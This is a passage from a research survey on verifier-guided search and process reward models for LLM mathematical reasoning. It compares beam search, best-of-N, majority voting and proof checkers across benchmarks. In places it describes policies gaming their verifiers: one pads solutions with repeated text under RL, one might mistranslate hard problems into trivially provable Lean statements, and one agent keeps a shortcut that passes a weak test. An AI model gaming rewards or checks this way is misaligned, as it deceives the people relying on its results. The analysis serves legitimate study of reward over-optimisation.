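| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, best-of-N | 88.4 | 76.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PRM beam search | 87.5 | 76.6 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maximin search | 89.3 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, best-of-N | 89.6 | 65.8 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, PRM beam search | 91.4 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
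| Phi-3.5-mini, maximin search | 91.2 | 70.2 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search beats PRM beam search by an average of 17–35% in relative terms. Their published accuracies give average relative gains of 28% for Qwen at the smaller budget and 3% at the larger, and 26% and 9% for Phi. These averages depend heavily on AIME, because each set of 30 problems counts as much as the 500 in MATH-500. For Qwen at the smaller budget, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, or from just under three problems to five. That rise accounts for 22 of the 28 percentage points.

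Best-of-N is the harder test because it does not use step scores to prune. With Qwen, maximin search beats it by two points (ten problems) on MATH-500 and ties with it on AIME at both budgets. The 4.4-point lead with Phi on MATH-500 is more convincing. The method also adds only about 0.3% to the running time. But plain PRM beam search improved on MATH-500 with both policies when the budget grew from 16 to 64, so there was no decline on that benchmark for the new rule to fix.

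A separate test added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. If the scores run from 0 to 1, as PRM scores usually do, noise of that size hides almost all the information in them. The test may therefore mostly show that Qwen, which solves 70% of MATH-500 without search, can solve these problems with little guidance.

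### Training a better verifier

Better training might remove a verifier's errors, whereas a search rule can only limit their effect. Measuring the verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions cannot show whether training has removed them. Testing that requires increasing the number of candidates, or training a policy against the score, and checking whether the accuracy of the resulting solutions keeps pace with their scores.

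*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* does the least of this. The method repairs rollout labels in two stages. First, a language model checks whether a later step in each successful rollout corrected the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the bakery problem, three rollouts from "4 × 6 = 26" reached 15, but only by correcting the arithmetic, so the hard label changes from 1 to 0.

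The second stage deals with correct steps that got low labels because the policy later failed. The developers train a PRM, use it to rescore its own training data, replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold, and train again. If a true statement about fractions is labelled 0 and the PRM scores it 0.9, the new label is 0.9. But a PRM that gives "4 + 6 = 10" a score of 0.9 will overwrite a correct label in the same way. The method therefore relies on the first stage leaving so few bad labels that, when the label and the score differ widely, the label is wrong more often than the score.

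On ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first error in a fixed solution, the average score rose from 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. The gain was much smaller when the verifier had to choose among new solutions. Best-of-8 accuracy with a 14-billion-parameter policy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, but a majority vote over the same eight samples, with no verifier, got 75.8%. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the majority vote did better than the verifier, at 66.3% to 65.4%. The team didn't use the PRM for reinforcement learning, and choosing among eight samples put little optimisation pressure on it.

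Cleaner labels don't help a PRM catch mistakes that never appear in its training data. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a second model, the generator, to supply such mistakes. The generator takes a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it to contain an error. It gets +1 if the PRM accepts the wrong step, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The PRM gets +1 for a right judgement and −1 for a wrong one. Once the PRM has learned to catch errors like "4 × 6 = 26", the generator must produce subtler ones to be rewarded. On a dice problem, it went from miscounting the odd faces to taking a plain average of probabilities where a weighted one was needed.

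During training, the generator thus looks for steps that the verifier overrates, as a search would do later. But it looks only among edits of reference solutions, which may differ from the mistakes a policy makes by itself. A fixed program also decides whether each edited step is correct by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference, so it could mark a valid step as wrong just for being different.

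Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four larger models, with at most five samples per step. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best rival PRM, but averaging their per-benchmark results gives a gain of about 2.3. On MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the training data, the new PRM matched the rival or scored slightly lower.

The reinforcement learning result is more interesting, because training gives a policy many chances to exploit a verifier's weaknesses. Training Gemma-3-12B with Juneja and colleagues' PRM as the reward raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% for training on final answers and 83.0% for the rival PRM. This is good evidence that the reward was useful for the length of that run. The main results don't show reward and accuracy together over the course of training, so we can't tell from them whether the two had begun to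 diverge. The PRM was also known to accept steps that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using the alternating series test on a series that doesn't alternate, and the policy might have learned to exploit this in a longer run.

### Verifiers tested against heavier search

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put their verifier under much more optimisation pressure. Their hierarchical reward model is trained on single steps and on pairs of consecutive steps merged into one. A merged pair counts as good if its second step is good, even if the first was wrong. So "4 + 6 = 10" followed by "no, each tray holds 6, so 4 × 6 = 24" is a positive example, and the verifier learns to credit a solution for correcting an earlier mistake. It still scores new solutions one step at a time.

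In the tests, the policy generated N candidates for each step and the verifier chose one. The first two rows used step labels written by people, and the rest used labels from a tree search with an answer key.

| Labels and policy | Verifier | N = 2 (%) | N = 24 (%) | N = 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, Qwen2.5-72B | Ordinary PRM | 70.0 | 57.7 | – |
| Human labels, Qwen2.5-72B | Hierarchical | 72.2 | 80.0 | – |
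| Search labels, Qwen2.5-72B | Ordinary PRM | 23.3 | 48.8 | 70.0 |
| Search labels, Qwen2.5-72B | Hierarchical | 28.8 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| Search labels, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary PRM | 47.7 | 63.3 | 72.2 |
| Search labels, Qwen2.5-7B | Hierarchical | 50.0 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
| Search labels, DeepSeek-Math-7B | Ordinary PRM | 31.1 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| Search labels, DeepSeek-Math-7B | Hierarchical | 31.1 | 45.5 | 50.0 |

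The first pair looks like a clear case of over-optimisation and its cure, but the second experiment fits that pattern less well. With the same 72-billion-parameter policy, the ordinary PRM became steadily more useful as N grew. It clearly declined with only one of the three policies, falling from a peak of 46.6% at N = 64. The second experiment used different labels and kept solutions to about six steps, which gave the verifier fewer chances to make mistakes. The test set was also small, apparently about 90 problems, since all the accuracies are multiples of 1/90.

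The hierarchical model was ahead at the largest N in every comparison, and on MATH-500 it led by 73.6% to 68.8%. It seems to be a better verifier under heavy search, although its large advantage in the first experiment may not be typical. Wang and colleagues didn't have the computing power to try it in reinforcement learning.

Conditional reward modelling has faced both kinds of pressure. In this method, from *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026), the verifier estimates the probability h that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at each step, given that it was still on course before. The probability that the whole solution is right is then the product of (1 − h) over all steps. If the two steps of a bakery solution have h = 0.1 and h = 0.2, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

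This method trains the product of the step scores directly, whereas earlier work usually trained each score separately and multiplied them afterwards. Training pushes the product towards 1 for a solution with the right answer and towards 0 for one with a wrong answer. When the answer is wrong, it also trains the verifier to place the failure at the labelled first error.

For reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is log(1 − h), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the product. In the example, the rewards are −0.11 and −0.22, which add up to log 0.72, or −0.33. No reward can be above zero, so a policy can't raise its total by padding a solution with extra steps.

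Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on these rewards without checking any of its answers. With an ordinary PRM as the reward, the score rose sharply while accuracy fell, and the policy filled its solutions with repeated text. With conditional rewards, accuracy kept improving and reached 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary PRM and 76.2% for training on the answer key alone. Conditional rewards also beat the answer key on the other five benchmarks, though two of those are the small AIME sets. The verifier benefited indirectly from an answer key, because its training data came from problems with known answers.

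Zhang and colleagues also ran a rare direct test of what makes a verifier break down under search. They varied how much of the training data taught the verifier where the first error was, and kept the rest of the training the same. They then used each version for best-of-N on MATH-500.

| Share of first-error labels used | N = 8 (%) | N = 32 (%) | N = 128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
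| 10% | 52.4 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| 25% | 54.0 | 53.6 | 52.0 |
| 50% | 54.4 | 57.2 | 55.0 |
| All | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |

With no such labels, a larger search made the answers much worse, but with all of them, accuracy rose and then held steady. This result supports the repairers' position better than any other in these studies, because over-optimisation shrank as the verifier's training improved. Even so, the best verifier picked a right answer for only 56.6% of the problems, although coverage with 128 samples was 90.2%.

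### Going beyond the text of the solution

All these verifiers judge a solution by reading it. *GroundedPRM* (2025) adds outside evidence when making the training labels. It sends steps from a search tree to a mathematics tool and combines the tool's verdict with the final outcome. The tool rejects "4 × 6 = 26" whether or not the policy later recovers. As with the code checks in rStar-Math, a correct calculation that follows a wrong plan, such as "4 + 6 = 10", still passes, and only the final outcome can expose the mistake.

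An approach that needs fewer resources is to have a general-purpose model read the solution more carefully. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) show the model two attempts at a task and have it rate each on a 20-point scale. They score each attempt by averaging all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, rather than taking the most likely rating. If the model puts 60% on 14 and 40% on 16, the score is 14.8. They repeat this several times for each of three criteria: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of errors.

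The finer scores mainly remove ties. On one database task, a judge with a five-point scale gave a correct and an incorrect attempt the same rating in 88 of 100 trials, while the 20-point average rated the correct one higher in 77. Across many pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, a single evaluation picked the better attempt 74.7% of the time, and the average of 16 evaluations did so about 77.5% of the time. Kwok and colleagues explain that the gain levels off because averaging reduces random variation but leaves any bias unchanged.

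Their searches used only three to five attempts per task. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, choosing among five attempts raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%, while always choosing the best attempt would have given 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.2%, out of a possible 84.4%. The method therefore achieved between a quarter and two fifths of the possible gain, but these results don't show how it would perform with hundreds of candidates.

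In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the verifier runs its own checks. One model call breaks the attempt down into claims. Another works out what the task requires without seeing the attempt, so that a weak attempt can't lead it to set an easier goal. Further calls choose a check for each requirement, run it on the files the attempt left behind, and review the result. Fixed rules then turn the results into a verdict, and a check that crashes or can't run never counts as a pass.

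They tested it on recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, five per task. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, it chose a successful one 30 times. Kwok and colleagues' method did so 24 times with the same underlying model, and about 28 times in its strongest published version. A method got credit if a successful attempt came first or tied for first, which may favour a method that sorts attempts into a few verdicts over one that gives fine-grained scores.

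The verifier can also report problems while an agent is still working. This raised the same agent's score from 8 to 11 out of 12 on a sample of very hard mathematics problems from FrontierMath, and from 63 to 73 out of 87 on Terminal-Bench. In one FrontierMath problem, the agent's answer was wrong by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical check to detect, and the verifier refuted it by analysis. But the runs took about ten times as long, and the unaided agent didn't get the same extra time.

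One case also shows a weakness in ordinary outcome checks. The task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the corresponding eigenvector. The benchmark tested correctness on a single random matrix of each size and accepted a program that used an unstable shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices. Sun and colleagues' verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one where the result broke the condition stated in the task. The agent's own stress test had already shown a failure of this kind, but the agent had kept the shortcut.

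The verifier runs checks but still made six wrong choices. Two came from testing an attempt against files the agent had changed, two from reading a requirement too literally, and two from checks it couldn't run.

### Proof checkers

Testing 4,083 inputs can expose an error but can't rule out one on the next input, as a formal proof can. In a proof checker such as Lean, the user writes a statement and its proof in a precise language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. If the core program is sound, Lean, unlike a learned verifier, guarantees that an accepted proof is correct, however strange it looks. A search through a million candidates is therefore no more likely to get a false theorem past Lean than a search through ten.

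Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is the one people had in mind. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows how the formal and intended statements can differ. The conjecture is that any two corners of a polyhedron (a flat-sided shape that may have many dimensions) are joined by a short path along its edges. "Short" means that the number of edges on the path is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides.

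For a formal proof to disprove this conjecture, its statement would have to say that every polynomial bound fails for some polyhedron. If someone instead wrote down one particular bound, the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, Lean would also accept a correct disproof of that, but the proof would refute only the older Hirsch conjecture, which Francisco Santos disproved in 2010. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

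The gap matters more when a model also translates the question into formal language. A policy could turn the bakery problem into "4 + 6 − 9 = 1", and Lean would accept the proof because the equation is true. If training rewarded accepted proofs, the policy might learn to mistranslate hard questions into easy ones. To prevent this, either people have to set the formal statement in advance, or something, probably another learned verifier, has to judge the translation.

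Lean also gives little guidance during a search. It can confirm that the steps so far are valid and list what remains to be proved, but it can't show which of two valid openings is more likely to lead to a proof. A learned value model can make that choice. If the model overrates a branch, the search wastes time there or misses a proof, but Lean still won't accept an invalid proof.

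## Does more search improve results or make them worse?

Critics of verifier-guided search make three claims about larger budgets, and people often run them together:

- Accuracy falls. The search returns worse answers with a large budget than with a small one.
- Accuracy rises, but more slowly than under plain sampling, so sampling eventually overtakes the search.
- Accuracy is about the same as under plain sampling, but the search costs more.

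Each claim calls for a different response. If a larger budget lowers a search's accuracy from 60% to 55%, the operator should go back to the smaller budget. If the search rises from 60% to 65% while majority voting rises from 50% to 70%, a large search still beats a small one, but majority voting makes better use of the larger budget. If both methods reach 70% and the search generates three times as much text, the search wastes compute but is no less accurate. A fall in accuracy is the clearest sign of over-optimisation, because a search that only wasted its extra budget would do no worse than before.

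### When accuracy itself falls

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and equal budgets of up to 256 solutions. Both methods used the same PRM, which was really a value model because its labels came from rollouts. They added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total. Beam search was well ahead at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind.

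To see where the losses came from, they divided the problems into five levels by how often the policy solved them in 2,048 attempts, then raised the budget from 4 to 256:

- On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, but best-of-N did not.
- On the third and fourth levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-N.
- On the hardest level, neither method made much progress.

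The proposed explanation is that the verifier already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so stronger search mainly amplifies its errors. On harder problems, the policy seldom writes a correct solution by itself, so the verifier's guidance helps more. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. Lookahead generally performed worst at a given budget. Looking three steps ahead uses four times as much of the budget per path, so a budget of 256 covers only 64 paths.

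Snell and colleagues suggest choosing the method by the problem's difficulty, which came close to matching best-of-N with a quarter of the samples. But that figure excludes the samples used to estimate difficulty, which numbered 2,048 per problem, eight times the largest search budget.

The scorer can matter more than the width of the search. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scorers on nearly 6,000 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was a PRM. The other used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the policy that generated it, and gave more probable text a higher score. They widened the beam from one path to four, and the widest search chose among up to 16 candidates at each step.

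| Policy | Perplexity, one path → four (%) | PRM, one path → four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 → 71.4 | 71.7 → 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 → 54.3 | 59.2 → 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 → 38.5 | 42.3 → 51.2 |

The two falls under perplexity are suggestive but not firmly established, because the standard errors at the widest beam are about three points. The gains with the PRM are relative to a single trace. Dalal and colleagues didn't give plain sampling an equal budget, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the search was worth the extra compute.

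They also derive a limit on the useful number of candidates. Suppose one candidate is right and leads the others by Δ in true quality, and each score includes Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong candidates gains about σ · √(2 ln(n − 1)) from the noise. That exceeds the right candidate's lead once n passes

n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² )

A moderately better scorer allows a much wider search. The limit is between two and three candidates when the lead equals the noise, and rises to 16 when the lead is 2.33 times the noise.

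The formula helps predict when selection becomes unreliable, but it doesn't give the point at which accuracy starts to fall, because it assumes exactly one right candidate however many the search draws. A real search also finds more right candidates as it widens. As explained earlier, random noise alone doesn't make a wider search worse, so if the falls in accuracy under perplexity are real, the scores must have systematically favoured wrong steps.

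More search can also lower accuracy when a PRM guides it. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the number of paths and the number of candidates per path together, from one to eight, on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks. Beam search guided by step scores maintained its accuracy on MATH, which resembles the PRM's training data. Accuracy began to fall at about five paths on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, and at about three on science questions. This fits the earlier experiment with first-error labels, where a larger search lowered accuracy with a poorly trained verifier but not with a well-trained one.

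### When plain sampling overtakes the search

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) provides the main evidence that search improves more slowly than sampling. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to solve GSM8K and MATH problems, then ran a step-level beam search with each model, using either a PRM or a value model trained on final answers. The search kept b partial solutions and sampled eight continuations of each. They compared the coverage of the b completed solutions with that of b independent samples.

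On GSM8K, search with a PRM led by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. At 16 solutions it was already behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. Search with a value model trailed by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH. Search coverage kept rising in all these comparisons, so they support the claim that search improves more slowly, but not that its results get worse.

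The comparison counts finished solutions and ignores how much text each method generates. Search samples eight candidates at every step, so finishing one solution takes roughly as much text as eight ordinary traces. Its 20-point lead over a single trace therefore overstates its advantage. At 32 solutions, search scored lower despite generating several times as much text, so accounting for text makes that result even worse for search.

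A second experiment comes closer to showing that more search makes results worse. Yu and colleagues fixed the beam at eight paths and increased only the number of candidates. Coverage did not improve, and in some settings it declined. The verifier had more candidates to choose from, but the search could still keep only eight paths.

The effect of search also depended on problem difficulty. With one finished solution, search helped most on MATH problems of medium difficulty, much as Snell and colleagues had found. With 32 solutions, the shortfall of DeepSeekMath's value-model search grew from 3 points on the easiest level to 24 on the hardest. Snell and colleagues' beam search did beat best-of-N on fairly hard problems at every budget, but they measured the accuracy of one chosen answer rather than coverage. Coverage on hard problems depends on rare successes, which many independent attempts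 are a good way to find.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues used rollouts to check each step of the value-model search on the problems it had failed to solve. They counted a partial solution as viable if any of its rollouts (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. In 77–89% of the failures, depending on the model and problems, the policy had produced at least one viable partial solution at some step, but the search had discarded every viable one. In the rest, the policy had produced none. The exact shares are uncertain because rollout labels contain the errors described earlier, but bad selection was clearly the more common problem. It was most common where viable partial solutions were rare, as Joo and Klabjan's analysis predicts.

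They tried two remedies that both rely less on the verifier's score for a partial solution. The first samples candidates with probability proportional to exp(score / temperature), so a higher temperature brings the choice closer to uniform. On MATH, this method increased the share of steps at which at least one viable prefix survived. The increase was 2.8 points at a temperature of 0.1 and 6.1 points at a temperature of 10.

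The better result came at a temperature of 10. If scores run from 0 to 1, this temperature makes the best possible candidate only about 10% more likely to be chosen than the worst, so the search was drawing eight of its 64 candidates almost at random. That this kept a viable prefix alive more often than taking the top eight counts against the verifier. Random selection keeps the set varied, which helps if only one viable prefix has to survive, but it doesn't raise the proportion of viable prefixes. A search that selects at random is little more than plain sampling with extra computation.

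The other remedy completes each partial solution once, has the verifier score the finished solution, and mixes that score with the original score. Replacing the original score entirely worked best, adding 1.7 points on MATH, while an equal mixture lost 0.8 points. Yu and colleagues measured both remedies only at the selection stage, so their results don't show whether a complete search would have solved more problems.

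### What coverage leaves out

Coverage favours plain sampling because it counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, even when nobody can tell which one. A user without an answer key must choose one answer, and a search that discards most of the wrong solutions can make that choice easier, even if it sometimes discards all the right ones.

Suppose the weak policy faces a hundred problems like the bakery one. Eight independent samples include the right answer 94% of the time, but a majority vote tends to return the wrong one. With search, a verifier chooses one opening for each problem and the policy writes all eight traces from there. If the verifier chooses "4 × 6 = 24" on 90 problems and "4 + 6 = 10" on ten, coverage drops to about 90%, because the policy can't solve the ten from that opening. On the other 90, half the traces reach the right answer and the wrong answers are scattered,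 so the vote is usually right. Search therefore lowers coverage by about four points but makes the majority vote much more accurate.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is only an upper limit on single-answer accuracy unless something, such as a proof checker, can identify the right solution. Coverage is also a sensible measure for developers who have an answer key and are searching for correct traces to train on. These results give those developers a good reason to try plain sampling first.

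### The same accuracy at a higher cost

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured the accuracy of a single chosen answer. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with the PRM released for it, on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7 | 82 |
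| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4 | 82 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2 | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |
| At least one of 8 samples right | 79.8 | 82 |

Beam search generated 2.6 times as much text as best-of-8, and MCTS nearly 11 times as much, but neither differed significantly from best-of-8 in accuracy. This supports the claim that these two methods generate more text for the same accuracy. With 23 problem sets, though, the test could easily miss a real difference of a point or so.

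The average for MCTS also depends heavily on one set of multiple-choice science questions, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would be slightly ahead, at 73.0% to 72.6%. MCTS solved 15 of 60 recent AIME problems, and best-of-8 solved 9. Sixty problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result would fit the idea that search helps most where the policy performs poorly.

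Greedy best-first search did much worse, partly because it reached a finished solution only 53% of the time. It always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree. An early step may keep a high score because there has been little chance for error yet, so the search can keep returning to the start of the problem. Its low accuracy is therefore little evidence of whether the verifier picks wrong answers.

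Cinquin and colleagues also varied the amount of search directly, raising the number of candidates at each step from 6 to 20 in a search that kept only one path. This more than tripled the amount of text generated, but accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%. They attribute the lack of improvement to the PRM's step scores, which were less reliable early in a solution. Best-of-8 depends less on those scores because it ranks only finished solutions.

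The experiment covered one policy and one PRM. With best-of-8, the policy already scored above 93% on seven of the 23 sets, which left little room for any method to improve on those sets. Cinquin and colleagues expect the same result from other PRMs with the same weaknesses, but didn't test any.

### Where guided search does better

The theoretical case for search is strongest for long solutions. If a solution has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right half the time, only about one in a million complete samples will be right. A search that could recognise the right step would need only a few candidates at each step.

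He and colleagues prove a version of this. Their beam search uses samples to estimate the probability of each continuation, drops the rare ones, and keeps the most probable partial solutions. A reward model then chooses among the finished solutions. The number of samples needed for the guarantees can grow exponentially with solution length for best-of-N, while the main term for this beam search grows only polynomially.

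The proof assumes that the right partial solution is more probable than every other partial solution of the same length. The bakery problem breaks this condition. The policy takes the right first step with probability 0.6, but the complete right path has a probability of 0.3, which is lower than the 0.4 probability of the path through 10 to the answer 1. He and colleagues give another example that breaks the condition. In their example, a search that keeps one path loses the right solution at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

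A trained verifier can provide information that the policy's own probabilities lack. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) splits each step into a plan and its execution. In the bakery problem, the plan might be "find how many rolls the baker made", and the execution "4 × 6 = 24". The search scores several plans, keeps the best, and then tries several ways to carry them out. It therefore generates less text before dropping a bad plan, and an arithmetic error in one execution doesn't make it discard a good plan. The policies in this table are Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and the verifier has 32 billion.

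| Benchmark and budget | Guided search | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, small | 91.4% with 601 tokens | 83.4% with 646 tokens |
| GSM8K, large | 94.9% with 4,917 tokens | 87.6% with 5,203 tokens |
| MATH, small | 61.0% with 2,021 tokens | 41.0% with 1,675 tokens |
| MATH, large | 72.6% with 15,553 tokens | 51.4% with 13,157 tokens |

Search accuracy rose throughout this range and stayed well ahead. Token counts understate the compute search uses, because they leave out most of the compute used by the verifier, which is four times the size of the policy. By Wei and colleagues' rough formula, the verifier would raise total compute about fivefold. Search stays ahead even after this correction. The small MATH search would then use about as much compute as 10,000 tokens of plain sampling, and the majority vote reached only 51.4% with 13,000.

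There is no comparison with best-of-N using the same verifier. A verifier that large might also have chosen well among complete solutions, in which case the gain would come from the verifier rather than from using it to guide the search. Outside mathematics, beam search with STAIR's trained PRM improved the policy's answers.

Fadeeva and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested steering methods alongside a vote that used a PRM only at the end. Their policy had 1.5 billion parameters and their verifiers had 7 billion. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The last column gives the estimated computation per MATH problem, in trillions of operations.

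| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per problem | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trace | 47.9 | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote over 25 traces | 56.2 | 14,778 | 45 |
| Vote over 25 traces, weighted by PRM scores | 59.4 | 14,791 | 253 |
| Beam search on step scores | 46.0 | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search on step scores, then a majority vote | 57.0 | 19,911 | 340 |
| Beam search on a value model's scores, then a majority vote | 60.7 | 12,639 | 217 |
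| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 63.1 | 15,179 | 290 |

Beam search guided by step scores was less accurate than a single trace and used more than 30 times as many tokens. Most of the lost accuracy came from how the search chose its final answer. Choosing by a vote among its five finished solutions instead raised accuracy by 11 points and added almost no text. The ordinary version had often returned a wrong answer even though the beam contained solutions with the right one.

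Scoring partial solutions with a value model also helped. A restatement of the problem can be correct without making progress, so it may get a high step score but not a high score from a value model. Beam search with a value model and a final vote beat the weighted vote over 25 traces by 1.3 points and used less text and computation.

The method in the last row, Fadeeva and colleagues' own, replaces strict ranking with chance. The policy proposes a step, and the search accepts it with probability

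(step score × value score)^α

Here α sets how strict the search is. With α = 10, it accepts a step with scores of 0.95 and 0.9 about 21% of the time, and one with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 only 0.3% of the time. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five traces this way and takes a majority vote.

This resembles the random selection that Yu and colleagues tried, but here the test covers the whole search. The results also differ on how far to trust the verifier. Accuracy was 59.5% with weak guidance (α = 1), peaked at α = 10, and fell to 62.5% at α = 20. Following the scores closely therefore helped, as long as the search kept some randomness. Beam search with the same two scores and a vote reached 60.8%, so the randomness added about two points.

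The plain majority vote used less than a sixth of the computation of the best method because it had no verifier to run. With the same computation, it could have used about 160 traces instead of 25, but the table does not include a vote of that size. Increasing the number of traces from 5 to 25 raised its accuracy from 53.0% to 56.2%, so a larger vote might have closed some of the gap with the best method.

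### Tests on stronger models

Most of this evidence comes from policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and much of it from GSM8K and MATH, which date from 2021. None of the experiments used a model close to the strongest ones of 2026. Two tests used larger models, and both had results unfavourable to step-level search.

In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models, including one with 235 billion parameters, on AIME problems and GPQA. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply when beam search kept more than two paths. Models without special training in reasoning declined more gently, and GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B levelled off or declined. These declines are in absolute accuracy, and the models are much stronger than those in the other studies. But the search ranked partial solutions by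 the model's own probabilities, with no learned verifier, so the result extends what Dalal and colleagues found for perplexity and can't show how a good PRM would have performed.

*HyPER* (2026) includes a small test that does use a PRM. The policy was a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason at length before answering, and all the methods used comparable amounts of computation. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a majority vote over complete traces solved 25. REBASE, a tree search, solved 24 with eight branches and 25 with 16. A search guided by a PRM solved 22, as did a version of MCTS.

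A gap of three problems could be chance. The test was also a side experiment in a paper whose own method works with complete paths, so there was little reason to tune the tree searches. *HyPER* suggests that models of this kind have learned to write one coherent line of thought, and that forcing them to branch at each step disrupts it.

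## Do verifier scores and self-judgements track correctness?

A score can predict whether a solution's final answer is correct without showing which of its steps are valid. Trained verifiers seem to be better at predicting correct answers than at identifying valid steps, and many of the tests on which they do well measure only the first ability. It is unclear whether a model judging its own work can do either.

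### Scores early and late in a solution

Cinquin and colleagues measured how closely their PRM's scores followed the correctness of the final answer. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Squaring the correlations shows that the scores account for about a quarter of the variation in correctness near the end and about a seventh ten steps earlier.

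Early scores are less informative, which favours methods that use only the scores of finished solutions, such as best-of-N. The team's version of MCTS also scored only the end of each rollout, then averaged those scores up the tree. It had the best average rank of the tree searches they tried. Beam search relies on the early scores because it has to rank partial solutions.

Some of the decline is unavoidable, because an early step doesn't settle the outcome. Suppose a perfect scorer gives each opening of the bakery problem the weak policy's true chance of reaching the correct answer from there, which is 0.5 for "4 × 6 = 24" and 0 for "4 + 6 = 10". The policy chooses the first opening 60% of the time, so it succeeds 30% of the time. The variance of the scores is 0.06 and the variance of the outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the correlation between them is √(0.06/0.21), or about 0.53. A correlation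 of 0.37 ten steps from the end may therefore be closer to the maximum possible than it looks. The 0.5 near the end is harder to explain this way, because by then the answer is nearly settled.

The correlations also pool solutions to different problems. High PRM scores on easy problems can raise the correlation, but they don't help a search choose between two continuations of the same problem. For the last step's score, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.71 across the 23 problem sets.

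How step scores are combined also matters. Overall, correctness had a correlation of 0.58 with the lowest step score, 0.56 with the last and only 0.02 with the sum. The sum mostly measures length, because every extra step adds to it.

### Errors in rollout labels

Many PRMs learn from labels that contain errors. A rollout label can mark a wrong step as correct if the policy later recovers or reaches the right answer by chance, and a correct step as wrong if the policy later fails.

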